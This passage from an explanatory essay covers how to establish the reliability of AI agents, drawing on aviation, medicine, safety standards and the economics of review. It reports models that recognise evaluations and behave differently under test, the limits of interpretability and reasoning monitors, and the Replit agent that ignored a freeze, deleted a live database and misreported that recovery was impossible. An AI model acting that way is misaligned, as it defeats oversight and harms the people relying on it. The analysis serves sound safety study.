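| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 300,000 years |

Good agents often fail such a test. An agent that makes one mistake in every 2,000 requests has half the error rate that a 99.9% standard allows, but it would get through 3,000 requests without a mistake only 22% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, an agent would need an error rate of about 1 in 28,000. The shop can allow for a few mistakes by testing longer. To support the same claim, it needs about 4,700 requests if the agent makes one mistake and about 6,300 if it makes two.

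The requests also have to differ from one another. If the shop runs 300 requests ten times each, it learns a lot about those 300, but its evidence about new requests is closer to what 300 trials would give than 3,000.

### A billion flight hours

The best-known target for extreme reliability comes from aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, limits each catastrophic failure condition to about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. A catastrophic condition would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

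British regulators derived the number from their work on Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems. Together, the systems should therefore cause less than one severe accident per ten million flight hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them.

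By the rule of three, proving this from observation alone would take three billion flight hours without the failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying non-stop. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA made the same point with a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that a single failure of a system that only just met this target would take, on average, 1.14 million years to appear with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

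Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli used data from six experimental programs to extrapolate how each one's failure rate would change as programmers removed bugs. They estimated that finding the last bug that needed to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The worst bugs tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

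Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a rational observer should believe. Suppose a system has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, its failure rate is constant, and the observer had no opinion about it beforehand. The chance that it runs for another *t* hours without a failure is then

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

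A system that has run for a month without failing has an even chance of running for another month without failing. An observer who wants even odds that it will run for a billion hours must first watch it run for a billion hours. Someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and then expects it to run for a million must essentially have believed that it would before the test began.

Strong confidence therefore has to come from something other than the test. One possible source is the developer's record with earlier products. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successful releases, the eleventh would have a 92% chance of success. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good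 measure of similarity for software.

Confidence in an aircraft's safety comes mainly from how it is designed and built. The FAA does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe normally takes several failures at once, and engineers can measure the parts separately. Two independent parts that each fail once in 30,000 flight hours will fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. Engineers also look for shared causes of failure, which would make this calculation wrong. For complex software, the FAA relies on disciplined checks of the requirements, design and code, and it treats numbers as a complement to engineering judgement. This kind of argument is hard to make for a foundation model because nobody can divide it into parts with known failure rates or trace its weights back to requirements.

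### Where observation is enough

These results concern extreme targets. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, so someone who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still agreed with their earlier paper but objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from it. How much anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

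Butler and Finelli describe one favourable case, a system that works slowly but can be tested quickly. Testing to their target takes 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 1.3 years for one that receives a single input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second.

The refund agent is a system of this kind. The shop waits almost four months for 3,000 new requests, but if the agent needs ten seconds for each, it can work through 3,000 old ones in about eight hours. Staff would then need 250 hours to judge the answers, at five minutes per case. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini made the related point that when fast computers make it easy to run many tests, the main doubt is whether the test equipment works and whether the component that marks the answers can be trusted.

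So the shop can plausibly establish 99% or 99.9% accuracy by testing alone. To establish 99.999%, staff would have to know the right answer to 300,000 requests. They probably don't, since two experienced employees may disagree about one letter in 20.

### Evidence from millions of users

A large AI service handles far more cases than any aircraft. At 100 million requests a day, it completes 300 million trials in three days. If none failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 100 million, and a month without a failure would put it below one in a billion. A request is not a flight hour, so this isn't the same standard as aviation's. Scale is the best answer to Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, because a few weeks of heavy use can replace thousands of years of waiting. But it works only under four conditions, and AI services rarely meet all of them.

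The limit on the failure rate assumes that someone notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine medical studies, warns against accepting a report of "zero events" without asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, in how many patients, and for how long. If people notice only a share *d* of failures, the limit becomes 3/(*dn*). For example, if customers report one of every 1,000 wrong answers, 300 million requests without a complaint put the failure rate below one in 100,000, not one in 100 million. Many customers wouldn't complain, because someone wrongly told that the return period is over may believe it. Checking every answer is impractical too, since one person spending a minute on each would need 570 years.

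The model also has to stay the same. Providers often change models and harnesses, and strictly speaking, the count starts again each time. Littlewood and Strigini say the same about repairs. A fix can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and they see no way to become confident that it hasn't except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

A service's past record predicts its reliability only if future use resembles past use. Most of the 300 million requests have nothing to do with refunds. If one in 10,000 does, the service has seen 30,000 refund requests. Those can rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000 for refunds in general, but they are much weaker evidence about this shop's policy. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same software can be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another, and that nobody knows how to convert one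 figure into the other. A long record of reliability can also end abruptly. Their example is the Bell system's telephone switches, which reportedly kept to three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

Finally, people are exposed to the system while the provider gathers the evidence. If a serious failure occurs once in ten million requests, about 30 users will experience it in those three days. A provider can limit the harm by releasing a model to 1% of users first, but then it needs 300 days to gather the same evidence. For such cases, Littlewood and Strigini suggest setting a less demanding requirement at the start of a system's life and openly admitting that this is a social and political decision about acceptable risk. That is reasonable when the failures are wrong refunds, but much harder to defend when they kill people.

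### When tests differ from use

Companies usually test a system before release to avoid putting anyone at risk, so they need test cases that resemble real ones. Internal assessments can still mislead. Rabanser and colleagues point out that developers had judged the Replit assistant capable before it deleted a database.

A bridge that carries 50 tonnes will carry 40, so engineers can test it under a heavier load than it will meet in service. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software lacks this safeguard because digital systems don't respond smoothly to changes in their inputs, and software often has no identifiable load to increase. Language models have the same problem. One failed when Dong and colleagues slightly loosened its word limit.

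Real requests change over time, too. A shop that starts selling furniture will get letters about scratched table legs, which its old test set doesn't contain. Some customers also look for weaknesses in the agent. If one sentence makes the agent approve invalid refunds, and only one letter in 10,000 contains it by accident, a test of 1,000 letters will probably miss it. Once someone posts the sentence on a discount forum, it may appear in one letter in ten.

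Contamination makes test scores too high. If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the web, they may get into a model's training data, and the model can then reproduce an answer it couldn't have worked out. Agents with web access can also look up answers during the test, as some did on GAIA. The shop can largely avoid this by testing on its own private records.

### Models that recognise a test

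A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it can detect that it is being evaluated. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust more thoroughly during them than on the road. The laboratory measurements were correct, but they did not show what the cars emitted on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it, because test prompts tend to look different from real ones.

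In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort records of tests from records of real use. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. In system cards, the documents they publish with new models, developers also report that some models say a situation looks like a test, either in their reasoning or directly to the tester. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. This suggests that recognition was improving its test results, although suppressing activity inside a model can have other effects.

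Suppose an agent passes 3,000 tests but recognises 2,700 of them as tests, and behaves differently when it does. Only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in real use. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate there is 1% at 95% confidence, instead of the 0.1% that all 3,000 would have given.

A model's ability to recognise tests is probably a small problem for ordinary refund decisions, because testers can use old customer letters, which look like new ones and give the model little to recognise. Tests of rare disasters are more vulnerable. To find out whether an agent would delete a database under pressure, testers have to invent a crisis, and invented crises often look contrived. Recognition therefore weakens testing most for the worst failures, where real cases are too scarce to use instead.

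### Reading the inside

If testing can't provide enough confidence in a model, understanding how it works might. Engineers multiply the failure rates of an aircraft's parts to estimate the risk of a larger failure, and they trust the result because they know how the parts connect. Interpretability research might one day provide similar knowledge of a model.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that nobody can set firm limits on the errors of systems they don't understand. He said this keeps these systems out of financial and safety-critical work where even a few mistakes could do great harm, and that better interpretability would help set those limits. He compared the goal to a brain scan for models, and wanted the methods to detect most problems reliably by 2027. He also described an exercise in which one team planted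 a flaw in a model and others searched for it. Several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied to such hopes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Present methods explain only part of what happens inside a model, and researchers can't tell whether the unexplained part contains something important. They may therefore find a dangerous mechanism, but they can't rule one out. Nanda didn't think testing from outside would be highly reliable either. He recommended using interpretability as one layer of protection among several.

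Nanda's argument is more convincing for the claims that infrastructure needs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden flaw, and a scan detects such flaws 90% of the time with no false alarms. After a clean scan, the chance of a flaw is still about 1.1%. That improvement is valuable and equal to a good deal of testing, and the scan may also reveal flaws that stay hidden when a model detects that it is being tested. But 1.1% is far above one in a billion, and in practice nobody knows how often the scan detects flaws that weren't planted. Amodei's stated goal of detecting *most* problems is compatible with this. He and Nanda disagree more about how much anyone should rely on these methods than about what the methods can do.

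The written working of a reasoning model is easier to read, and a person or a second model can search it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to skip a required check. This can catch mistakes that don't show in the final answer. But the written reasoning isn't a reliable record of what produced the answer. In experiments Anthropic published in 2025, researchers added hints to questions, and models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

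This source of evidence may also be shrinking. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is less monitorable, meaning it reveals less about the model's behaviour. A company that relies on reading the reasoning therefore has to measure, for each new model, how many known mistakes its monitor still catches. When the monitor finds nothing, there may be nothing wrong, or the reasoning may no longer show the problem.

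### Drugs and human experts

People already depend on things they can't fully explain. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century with a poor understanding of how they work, and researchers still debate how paracetamol relieves pain. If patients can accept this, it seems excessive to require a complete explanation of a language model.

It is excessive, but the comparison also shows how much other evidence a drug needs. Medicine also uses the rule of three, by which a side effect that doesn't occur in a trial of 3,000 patients could still affect one patient in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says regulators want companies to apply the rule to some side effects reported only after a drug goes on sale. This is cautious, because it can make an effect look more common than it is.

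Trials alone can't detect rare harms, so trust in a drug also depends on safeguards beyond them. The factory makes the same tablet that patients took in the trial. The label lists the conditions the drug treats and the safe doses. Doctors and patients report harm for as long as the drug is on the market, and the regulator can withdraw it. Drug trials also account for a version of evaluation awareness. Patients may feel better because they know they are receiving treatment, so researchers give some of them a placebo and don't tell anyone who got what.

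A general-purpose chatbot has few of these supports. Its provider changes it, people use it for anything, and often nobody records the harm. A fixed snapshot of a model that does one job, with staff who look for mistakes and can switch it off, is much closer to a drug in this respect. The shop could arrange that without understanding the model's weights.

A formal test provides only a small part of the evidence that a human expert is competent. A candidate who answers 200 examination questions without a mistake has shown only that her error rate on such questions is probably below 1.5%. A driving test lasts less than an hour and proves almost nothing about fatal accidents, which most drivers never have. Examiners can rely on such short tests because they already know a great deal about people. They know, for example, that someone who can drive safely through a town in daylight can nearly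 always recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat. In Littlewood and Strigini's terms, the examiner starts with a strong, well-founded belief, and the test only has to confirm that the candidate is a normal member of a familiar population.

Foundation models are not part of that population. A model can pass a professional examination and then fail a task that any person who passed it could do, so its score is weaker evidence of ability than the same score from a person. Experience with models may eventually justify stronger conclusions, but each generation differs from the last in ways that nobody can yet measure.

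Experts also work under supervision before anyone relies on them alone. A junior surgeon, for example, operates for years beside a senior one who can take over. The shop can do something similar by having staff keep deciding every refund for four months while the agent makes its own decisions on the same letters. The shop records the agent's decisions but doesn't carry them out. The requests are real, no customer is exposed to the agent's mistakes, and the agent has few clues that it is being tested. If it gets all of the roughly 3,000 cases right, the shop has good evidence that this version of the model has an error rate below one in 1,000 on this year's letters.

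## When an imperfect system is worth deploying

An error rate of one in 1,000 may be too high for one job and far lower than another requires. Whether the shop should use its refund agent depends on how much a mistake costs, how much a correct decision is worth, and whether anyone reviews the decision before it takes effect.

### Assistance and automation

In assistance, a person reviews the model's output before it takes effect. For example, a clerk reads the agent's suggestion and then pays or refuses the refund. In automation, the output takes effect without review, so the money leaves the account as soon as the agent approves the refund.

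Rabanser and colleagues use this distinction to explain why coding assistants spread so widely despite their mistakes. A programmer who sees a bad suggestion can delete it in seconds. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

Review makes an unreliable agent useful only if checking its output takes less work than doing the task. If a clerk checking a refund decision has to reread the customer's letter, find the order and look up the policy, the agent has saved her no work. She also has to be able to recognise the agent's mistakes.

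### The break-even rule

Suppose a correct decision is worth *V* to the shop, a failure costs *L*, and each run costs *c*. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* and nobody reviews its work, the average gain per task is

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*

This is positive when

*p* > (*L* + *c*)/(*V* + *L*)

If a correct decision is worth $10, a failure costs $500 and a run costs 50 cents, the agent has to be right more than 98.1% of the time to make money. At 95%, successes earn $9.50 per request on average, but failures cost $25 and the run costs 50 cents, so the shop loses an average of $16 per request.

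Now suppose a clerk reviews each decision for $3 and catches 90% of the mistakes. Only 0.5% of requests then end in a loss, so losses average $2.50 per request. The shop gains $3.50 per request ($9.50 − $2.50 − $0.50 − $3), although the agent is no more accurate than before. This assumes that the clerk never rejects a correct decision and that the mistakes she catches cost nothing more.

Whether an imperfect system is worth deploying depends on the size of the loss. The last two columns of this table show the result per task for an agent that is right 95% of the time.

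| Loss per failure | Accuracy needed without review | Result without review | Result with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 52.5% | +$8.50 | +$5.95 |
| $50 | 84.2% | +$6.50 | +$5.75 |
| $500 | 98.1% | −$16 | +$3.50 |
| $5,000 | 99.8% | −$241 | −$19 |

When a failure costs less than about $67, the review costs more than it saves. When a failure costs more than $1,200, the shop loses money even with the review, so it should leave those requests to its staff or make failures cheaper.

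The reviewer's catch rate matters just as much. If each missed mistake loses the shop $500, a clerk who catches 99% of mistakes raises the gain to $5.75 per request, and one who catches less than 76% makes the shop lose money. In the experiment modelled on baggage screening, volunteers missed 30% of rare targets. A clerk who missed the same share of mistakes would leave the shop losing $1.50 per request.

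With a $500 loss and a 90% catch rate, the agent isn't worth using below 89.2% accuracy. From there to 99.3%, the shop does best with a reviewer, and above 99.3% it does best without one. Unattended use makes money above 98.1%, but it makes less than reviewed use until accuracy reaches 99.3%.

The rule compares the agent with doing nothing, which is rarely the alternative, since the shop has to answer its customers somehow. Suppose a clerk working alone costs $8 per request and gets 2% wrong. An unattended agent that costs 50 cents and gets 5% wrong saves $7.50 per request but makes three more mistakes per 100 requests. It is better than the clerk only if a failure costs less than $240.

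The success rate in the rule also has to be the rate for the whole job. Kahn describes an analysis by the AI researcher Kwansub Yun and the health consultant Claire Hast of three medical tools used in sequence. One reads mammograms with 90% accuracy, another turns recordings of examinations into notes with 85% accuracy, and a diagnostic tool with 97% accuracy uses the results. Their combined accuracy is given as 74%, the product of the three figures. That calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that any one of them spoils the diagnosis. Some wrong words in the notes would not affect the diagnosis, so Kahn's warning that one in four patients might get a wrong diagnosis is probably too pessimistic. Still, a hospital that looked only at the 97% would greatly overestimate the accuracy of the whole process.

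### Losses that an average hides

*L* is an average over failures whose costs may differ greatly. Suppose a wrong refund usually costs $20, but one failure in 10,000 costs $1 million, perhaps because the agent pays every customer in the database. The average loss is then $120, and the rule gives an expected gain of $3 per task at 95% accuracy.

A shop with 10,000 refunds a year would have about 500 failures a year and a disaster once every 20 years on average. It would have a 61% chance of getting through its first ten years without a disaster. Until one happened, its accounts would show a gain of $8 per task, or $80,000 a year, because they would include only the $20 losses. One disaster would cost more than 12 years of those gains. If the shop didn't have $1 million, it would go bankrupt despite the average gain of $3 per task.

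The shop can't measure such an average from its own failures, because only about one in 400 trials of 500 requests would include the disaster. For some kinds of loss, even a long record gives an unstable figure. Suppose no failure costs less than $20, and the chance that one costs more than *x* dollars is (20/*x*)ᵃ. If *a* is greater than 1, the average loss is 20*a*/(*a* − 1) dollars, which is $120 when *a* is 1.2 and $220 when *a* is 1.1. If *a* is 1 or less, there is no finite average. The shop couldn't tell from a few dozen failures which of these cases it faces.

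The shop would do better to make the disaster impossible by having the payment software cap the number of payments per hour. That would eliminate the $1 million loss and raise the average gain from $3 to $8. To achieve the same gain through accuracy alone, the agent would have to cut its error rate from 5% to about 1.2%.

### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, explained on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

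In February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot said. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, of which C$651 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The chatbot may not have used a foundation model, since Moffatt's conversation with it took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. But it answered customers automatically, and a chatbot built on a foundation model could make the same mistake.

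No employee saw the answer before Moffatt acted on it. Only the customer could have checked it, and the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was right and another wrong. A company therefore can't rely on customers to review its answers, even if it links to the correct policy.

The small sums make the case a useful test of the rule. Suppose a correct answer saves the airline a phone call costing C$8, a wrong one costs it C$800 and running costs are negligible. The chatbot would then have to be right 99% of the time to break even. But few customers take an airline to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. If only one wrong answer in 100 leads to a claim, the airline loses an average of C$8 per wrong answer. The chatbot then makes money as long as it is right more than half the time.

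The other 99 customers bear the losses from the wrong answers, so a company that counts only its own losses may deploy a system that does more harm than good. Anyone judging whether a system is worth having for everyone it affects has to include customers' losses in *L*, even those of customers who never complain.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that builds software from a conversation. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application and had declared a freeze, forbidding the agent to change anything without his permission. By his account, the agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but Lemkin was able to recover it.

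The agent could run a destructive command without Lemkin's approval, and the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. For that command, the arrangement was automation, although it looked like assistance because Lemkin was talking to the agent throughout. If he had believed the agent's mistaken report, the loss could also have become permanent.

Replit responded mainly by limiting the damage the same mistake could do. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate the databases that developers use for testing from the live ones. If an agent deletes a test database, the developer loses some time. He also promised easier restoration and a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan but not change anything. The company could introduce these measures without knowing why the agent had ignored the freeze, and they work even if the next model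 ignores freezes just as often.

### From pilots to production

Large companies are using agents more widely, but so far with little visible effect on profits. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at companies and other organisations in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents from organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Across all respondents, 37% said that AI had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025.

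Individuals were more positive, with eight in ten respondents saying AI had improved their own productivity. People can save time without their employer earning more, for example if they spend it checking other people's AI output or if the next stage of the work can't go faster. They may also overestimate their gains. The survey can't separate these explanations because it relies on self-reports.

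Among organisations that use AI, 44% said they were scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38%. The other 56% were experimenting or running pilots, but some had only just begun, so this figure is not a failure rate for pilots.

Pilots can make a system look more profitable than it will be in production. Staff often watch a pilot closely, so it measures how the system performs with human review, even when the company plans to remove that review. In the earlier example, the shop would gain $3.50 per request during the pilot and lose $16 once it removed the reviewer. Pilots are also too short to reveal rare disasters.

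Tinkoff and colleagues put most of the blame on companies' ability to absorb change, which they see as increasingly the constraint. About 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. But the group contained only 92 people, and a company that already profits from AI has more reason to reorganise around it. McKinsey also sells advice on reorganisation. Still, redesigning work can include deciding which outputs need a human check, so the organisational and reliability explanations overlap.

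### Where the extra code goes

Programming offers better evidence, because software records each stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. Their figures show the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone.

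| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a weak-link model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, where zero would mean that more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other at all. If *X* is the amount of code, *H* is human effort and both count equally, the output of one stage is

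*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

With human effort fixed, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. These figures are based on equal weights for code and human effort, chosen only as an illustration. Different weights would change the maximum gain, but there would still be a maximum.

More capable tools could raise the limit on output by producing code that needs less review, so unreliability is probably part of the bottleneck, but Demirer and colleagues did not measure how much it contributes. They also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users take time to find good ones. The study leaves out enterprise software and programs that companies write for their own use.

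*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the internal records of a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. The main estimate of AI's contribution is smaller, a factor of 1.46, because other changes affected everyone at the same time.

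The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, which implies that roughly nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company had moved much of its programming from assistance towards automation.

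That may have been a sensible choice. Programmers can usually undo a bad change, so many failures do little harm. He and colleagues found that the share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, and that AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. But these measures miss outages, security holes and code that becomes harder to maintain. The study also didn't measure what share of mistakes the reviewers caught, which the company would need to know to work out what a review is worth.

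Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported similar pressure, saying that the volume of AI-assisted work could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help review did not find it easier to keep up. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. He et al. found no such increase, although AI-written changes took about 20% longer to be merged into the main code after the first human review.

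### Does unreliability slow adoption?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the reliability metrics, expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. They separate the invention of new methods, such as language models, from innovation, which turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through society, which may require new laws, habits and forms of organisation. They argue that diffusion is slow where safety is critical. Rabanser and colleagues place reliability at the product stage and suggest that limited reliability is one reason agents have had only gradual economic effects.

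The rapid growth of AI companies' revenue seems to contradict this. At the company that He et al. studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer. A provider with many such customers sees its revenue grow very quickly.

Revenue measures what customers spend, though, and the number of pull requests from the same developers rose only about 1.7-fold over those months. People can also use a product heavily while distrusting it. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. The category included the complaint that checking the output defeats the purpose of using AI. Yet 81% of interviewees said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted from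 it.

The sample consisted of Claude users who chose to take part, so it leaves out anyone put off entirely by unreliability. Claude also classified the answers. Even so, the result is consistent with assistance spreading quickly while automation of high-stakes decisions lags behind. In that case, revenue can grow fast while adoption in safety-critical work stays slow. In McKinsey's surveys, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and 14% in 2026 reported that it had, which also suggests gradual change.

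The two views do conflict over what comes next. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that capability runs ahead of reliability and that institutions change slowly, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's impact. A technology can spread slowly through hospitals and still transform programming within a few years.

The break-even rule is another reason to be cautious about extrapolating from slow adoption. If a mistake costs $500, an unattended agent that is right 98% of the time loses 70 cents per task on average, while one that is right 99% of the time gains $4.40. A small improvement can therefore make a category of work profitable to automate. The change would be more gradual across the economy, because losses differ from task to task and companies need time to reorganise. To predict this change, researchers would need to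 know what share of work agents do without review, broken down by the cost of a mistake. Neither McKinsey's survey nor Anthropic's interviews provide that figure.

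## Safety standards, law and insurance

Industries in which mistakes can kill people have long used stricter checks where a failure would do more harm. Under their rules, engineers work out how much depends on each part and either build it to a matching standard or make sure that something else can contain its failures, so not every component has to be trustworthy.

### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems in places such as factories and chemical plants. Suppose an industrial oven's ordinary controller would let it overheat dangerously once a year, and the owner can accept an explosion at most once in 5,000 years. A separate cut-off then has to meet this limit:

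chance of failing when needed = tolerable accidents per year / dangerous demands per year = 0.0002/1

The standard sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels, or SILs.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
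| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

The cut-off needs safety integrity level (SIL) 3. The standard allows a controller that nobody can show to be reliable, with no SIL, as long as it can't interfere with the cut-off and the engineers don't claim that it fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years).

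Engineers can't measure rates like these for software, so IEC 61508 prescribes development methods for each level. DO-178C, the corresponding standard for aircraft software, also works this way. It has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none. Except at the lowest levels, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement.

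At level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a refund program pays if a return arrives within 30 days and the product is damaged or unopened. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough. The program should pay for a damaged, opened product that arrives in time and refuse one that arrives late. It should also refuse an undamaged, opened product that arrives in time. It should pay for an undamaged, unopened product that arrives in time.

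A foundation model breaks the assumptions behind these methods. Nobody can trace its weights to requirements, and reviewing the code doesn't help much. The program that runs a model consists mostly of multiplications that happen whatever the customer writes, so a single customer letter can exercise nearly all of it. A tester could reach full code coverage in an afternoon and still know almost nothing about which refunds the model will approve.

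Approval also applies to only one version of a program, and providers replace their models every few months. A company can avoid these changes by running its own fixed copy of an open model, but the problems with requirements and review would remain.

### A simple part that can overrule a complex one

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes a way around these problems. In his design, called Simplex, a complex controller normally runs the system because it performs better, while a simple controller that engineers have verified stands by. Decision logic switches control to the simple one before the system leaves the range of states from which it can still recover. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had new flight-control software and a second controller based on the older 747's control laws.

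Suppose a language model steers a warehouse robot that can't go faster than *v*. A separate circuit checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every *τ* seconds and can brake at a rate *b*. It has to brake when the distance falls to

*vτ* + *v*²/(2*b*)

At 2 metres per second, with a check every tenth of a second and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 1.2 metres. The circuit works regardless of why the model is heading towards the shelf.

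The design works only if a simple device can measure the danger and the fallback is safe. The refund service meets both conditions for large losses, since software can cap payments and refer larger ones to staff. A chatbot that explains medicines to patients meets neither, because no sensor measures how wrong an explanation is and refusing to answer can also do harm.

A model still has to be measured even if it has an override. If the oven's owner replaced the controller with a model that caused ten dangerous demands a year instead of one, the same cut-off would allow an explosion every 500 years. The owner would need a better cut-off or a better model.

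### What regulators accept

Aviation, medical and nuclear regulators have all begun to write guidance for machine-learning components, and keeping versions stable is a recurring concern. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes "learning assurance", which replaces some of the evidence that traceable code would provide. Developers define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that the training data cover those conditions, and freeze the model before approval. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed in service, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing.

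The FDA, the American medical regulator, can approve some changes to a device in advance. Under its December 2024 guidance, a manufacturer can submit a plan listing the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits a scanner company that retrains its own model on new images. It is much less useful to a company that rents a general model, because the provider decides what changes and the company may only find out afterwards.

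Nuclear regulators in Canada, Britain and the United States published joint principles on AI in 2024. They acknowledged that existing nuclear standards don't fully cover AI, and advised designers to use the rest of the system to manage the consequences of an AI failure.

All this guidance works best for a narrow model with a known range of inputs. Developers can describe the runways a landing camera will see, but they would struggle to describe every letter a customer might write.

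### Safety cases

Where no checklist fits, engineers can make a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

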